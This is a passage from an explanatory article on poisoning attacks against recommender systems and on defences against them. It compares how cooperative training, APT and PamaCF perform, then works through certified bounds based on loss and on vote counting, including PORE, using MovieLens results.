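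They tested the defence against attackers who knew 40 per cent of the data and added 3 per cent fake users to promote five films. The last attack in the table accounts for the defence by alternating between the defender's rounds of extra ratings and its own optimisation. The figures are HR@50 in per cent for random target films on the smaller data set, where it was 5.4 without an attack.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Cooperative training |
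|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack | 20.5 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 20.4 | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 34.5 | 31.5 | 4.9 |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 39.5 | 38.6 | 9.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 42.8 | 33.6 | 9.8 |
| The same, optimised against the defence | 50.1 | 47.8 | 10.3 |

Perturbing the parameters did little here and sometimes made matters worse. Cooperative training removed almost all of the effect of the first three attacks and about nine tenths of the effect of the others. It also improved ordinary recommendations, raising the hit ratio on real ratings held back for testing from about 24 to 32 per cent.

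Cooperative training did less well on the larger data set, which has a million ratings. It held the first four attacks, and one based on a generative neural network, to a hit ratio below 9 per cent. But under Wang and colleagues' own two attacks, the target films had higher hit ratios with the defence (35.9 and 36.6 per cent) than without it. The paper gives two different sets of figures for these attacks without the defence, all between 22 and 31 per cent. If enough fake users influence the early models, the agreed predictions can spread the attack's effect into cells that no fake user filled in.

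Even the attack that accounts for the defence does not solve the three-level problem exactly, because it relies on a shortcut like Huang and colleagues' "poison model". The 10.3 per cent figure is therefore a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

### Defences against an attack they did not anticipate

In April 2026, Xie and colleagues tested APT and PamaCF against newer attacks on the larger MovieLens data set. The table gives HR@10 in per cent for Tang and colleagues' attack and its sharpness-aware version.

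| Victim model and attack | No defence | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, Tang and colleagues | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| BPR, sharpness-aware | 1.81 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| LightGCN, Tang and colleagues | 1.86 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| LightGCN, sharpness-aware | 2.59 | 2.53 | 2.16 |

Both defences weakened both attacks, but the sharpness-aware attack still did better against a defended model than the older attack did against an undefended one. The comparison does not include results on clean data. Xie and colleagues say elsewhere that Tang and colleagues' attack raised HR@10 by 16 per cent on BPR and 22 per cent on LightGCN, which would put the clean values near 1.1 and 1.5. By that estimate, APT removed a little over a third of the sharpness-aware attack's gain on BPR and only about 6 per cent on LightGCN. PamaCF removed between 40 and 50 per cent on both.

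Xie and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the defences work. But the reductions are modest, given that the attackers had not optimised against either defence. Together with the cooperative training results, these reductions suggest that robustness to one set of attacks carries over only partly to others, and that it is hard to predict how much.

### A bound on the loss

A certificate avoids this uncertainty because it covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, gives one for owners who filter out extreme examples before training. Suppose that the attacker plants m examples, each of which must pass the filter. Then, for any parameters θ the owner cares to try, the poisoned model's loss on the clean data is at most

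L(D, θ) + m × max ℓ(θ; x, y),

where the maximum runs over all single examples (x, y) that pass the filter.

The shared loss used earlier to simplify availability attacks is never smaller than the loss on the clean data alone. Training minimises the shared loss, so its value at any θ is at least as large as its value at the trained model. At that θ, no planted example can have a higher loss than the worst one the filter allows, which gives an upper bound on the trained model's clean loss. The owner then looks for the θ that makes this bound smallest, so computing the certificate is a minimax problem.

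For the nine genuine ratings from −2 to 2 listed above, the squared errors around 0 add up to 12. If the attacker can plant two ratings, the best θ is 0 and the bound is 12 + 2 × 4 = 20. This certificate is valid but loose, because the most harmful attack, which plants 2 twice, raises the loss on the genuine ratings only to 13.2. Planting 2 and −2 does bring the total loss up to 20, but these ratings cancel out, so the estimate stays at 0 and they do no harm.

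It also depends on assumptions that Costa and colleagues state. The bound concerns training data, so it applies to future users only if their average loss is close to the average loss on the training data. It also assumes that the filter keeps every genuine example. If the owner deletes every rating more than 1 away from zero, the bound in the example falls to 12 + 2 × 1 = 14. But this rule also deletes the genuine −2 and 2, which the calculation still counts as training data. Finally, the attacker must have no influence over the filter's limits, because otherwise the set of permitted examples would depend on the attack.

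The argument has two further difficulties for recommenders. It holds only if training reaches the global minimum, which matrix factorisation does not guarantee. More importantly, average loss is a poor measure of the effect on a single film. Lam and Riedl's fake profiles promoted their targets while hardly changing the mean error.

### Counting votes

Another kind of certificate needs no assumption about the loss. Suppose the owner divides the users into 100 separate groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on whether film X or film Y should rank higher. The result is 70 to 30. A fake user belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote, whatever ratings it gives. The vote therefore withstands 19 fake users, who can reduce the majority to 51 to 49 if each is in a different group, but a twentieth could produce a tie.

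In general, a majority of m withstands (m − 1)/2 changed votes, rounded down, so a majority of 40 withstands 19. The argument holds for neural networks and simple models, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. It requires a rule that assigns each account to a group independently of the others, such as by the last two digits of an account number that the user cannot choose. Otherwise one new account could move others between groups and change many votes. The drawback is that each model learns from only 1 per cent of the users.

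A matrix factorisation model has a vector only for the users in its training data, so only one of the 100 models in this example could make personal recommendations to Anna. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains each model on a random sample of s users, and the samples can overlap. Each model recommends a few items to each user in its sample. An item's score for Anna is the share of all the models that recommend it to her, and her final list is the N items with the highest scores.

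PORE, which the paper presents as the first provably robust recommender framework, certifies a number r for each user. If an attacker adds at most e fake users, at least r of the N items on the list the user would get without the attack will still be recommended, even if each fake user rates every item. The proof bounds how much e extra users can change the probability that a random sample leads to a given item being recommended, then uses that bound to find how many of the original items must still rank high enough to stay on the list.

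Computing the exact scores would require training a model on every possible sample. Jia and colleagues instead trained 100,000 models, each on a sample of 200 users for the smaller MovieLens data set and 500 for the larger one. They bounded the scores with standard confidence intervals, so that the chance that any user's certificate is wrong is at most 0.1 per cent.

### How many fake users PORE can withstand

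Counting votes gives an upper limit on the certified budget. In the paper's default setting, each model recommends one item to each of its users, and the final list has ten. In the best case, every model trained on a sample that contains Anna but no fake users votes for the same item. To push that item off her list, the attacker needs ten other items to each get more votes, so more than ten times as many votes in total. A guarantee is therefore possible only while more than one in eleven of the samples containing Anna is free of fake users.

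This allows at most 10 fake users on the smaller data set, or 1.1 per cent of the genuine ones, with samples of 200 out of 943 users. It allows at most 27 on the larger, or 0.45 per cent, with samples of 500 out of 6,040. PORE certifies lower budgets in practice, since samples without fake users do not all produce the same recommendations. Most of the recommender attacks described earlier used about 1 per cent fake users.

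The advantage over older voting certificates comes from the ten places on the list. Jia and colleagues adapted a classifier certificate that compares items one pair at a time. Its guarantee disappears once about half of the samples contain a fake user, which takes nine fake users on the larger data set. On a third data set, with ten million ratings, a single fake user removed the guarantee entirely.

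The limit also applies to large platforms. When there are many users, the largest budget that can be certified is about 2.4/s of the user base, where s is the number of users in each sample, so certifying even 1 per cent requires samples of no more than 240 users. That may be enough to learn from on MovieLens, but is unlikely to be enough for a shop with millions of products. Jia and colleagues also report that smaller samples make the system more robust but less accurate.

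The loss of accuracy on MovieLens was small. The table gives the percentage of the ten recommended items that the user had actually rated.

| Base recommender | Smaller data set, one model | Smaller, PORE | Larger data set, one model | Larger, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item neighbourhoods | 33.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 26.3 |
| BPR | 35.0 | 35.2 | 32.4 | 36.3 |

These figures come from samples of 300 and 1,000 users, for which the ceilings fall to 6 and 13 fake users. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy with smaller samples. The main drawback is the amount of computing. Training the 100,000 models for the larger data set involves processing about 50 million user histories, more than 8,000 times as many as training a single model on all the users, though the owner can train the models in parallel. Far fewer models are enough to make good recommendations; the extra ones tighten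 the certificate. For the data set with ten million ratings, the researchers used only 1,000 models.

The calculation also starts from a clean table of ratings and adds hypothetical fake users to it, so an owner whose data already contain fake users cannot apply it directly.

For a seller's attack, the larger gap is that PORE does not limit how many people see a promoted item. If PORE guarantees that nine of Anna's ten items will stay on her list, an attacker could still fill the tenth place, and could do so with the same product for every user. The hit ratio would then be 100 per cent, and the certificate would still hold. Jia and colleagues claim robustness only against availability attacks and leave a limit on promotion to future work.

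Such a limit would be much harder to reach with the same votes. To keep the target out, ten genuine items must each receive more votes than the attacker can give the target. If each model recommends one item, the votes of the honest samples are split among those ten, so fewer than one in eleven of Anna's samples may contain a fake user. On the larger data set, one fake user already appears in 8 per cent of the samples and two in 16 per cent, so at best the guarantee would cover one fake user. If each model recommended ten items instead, it could vote for all ten genuine items, and the guarantee could cover at most eight fake users.
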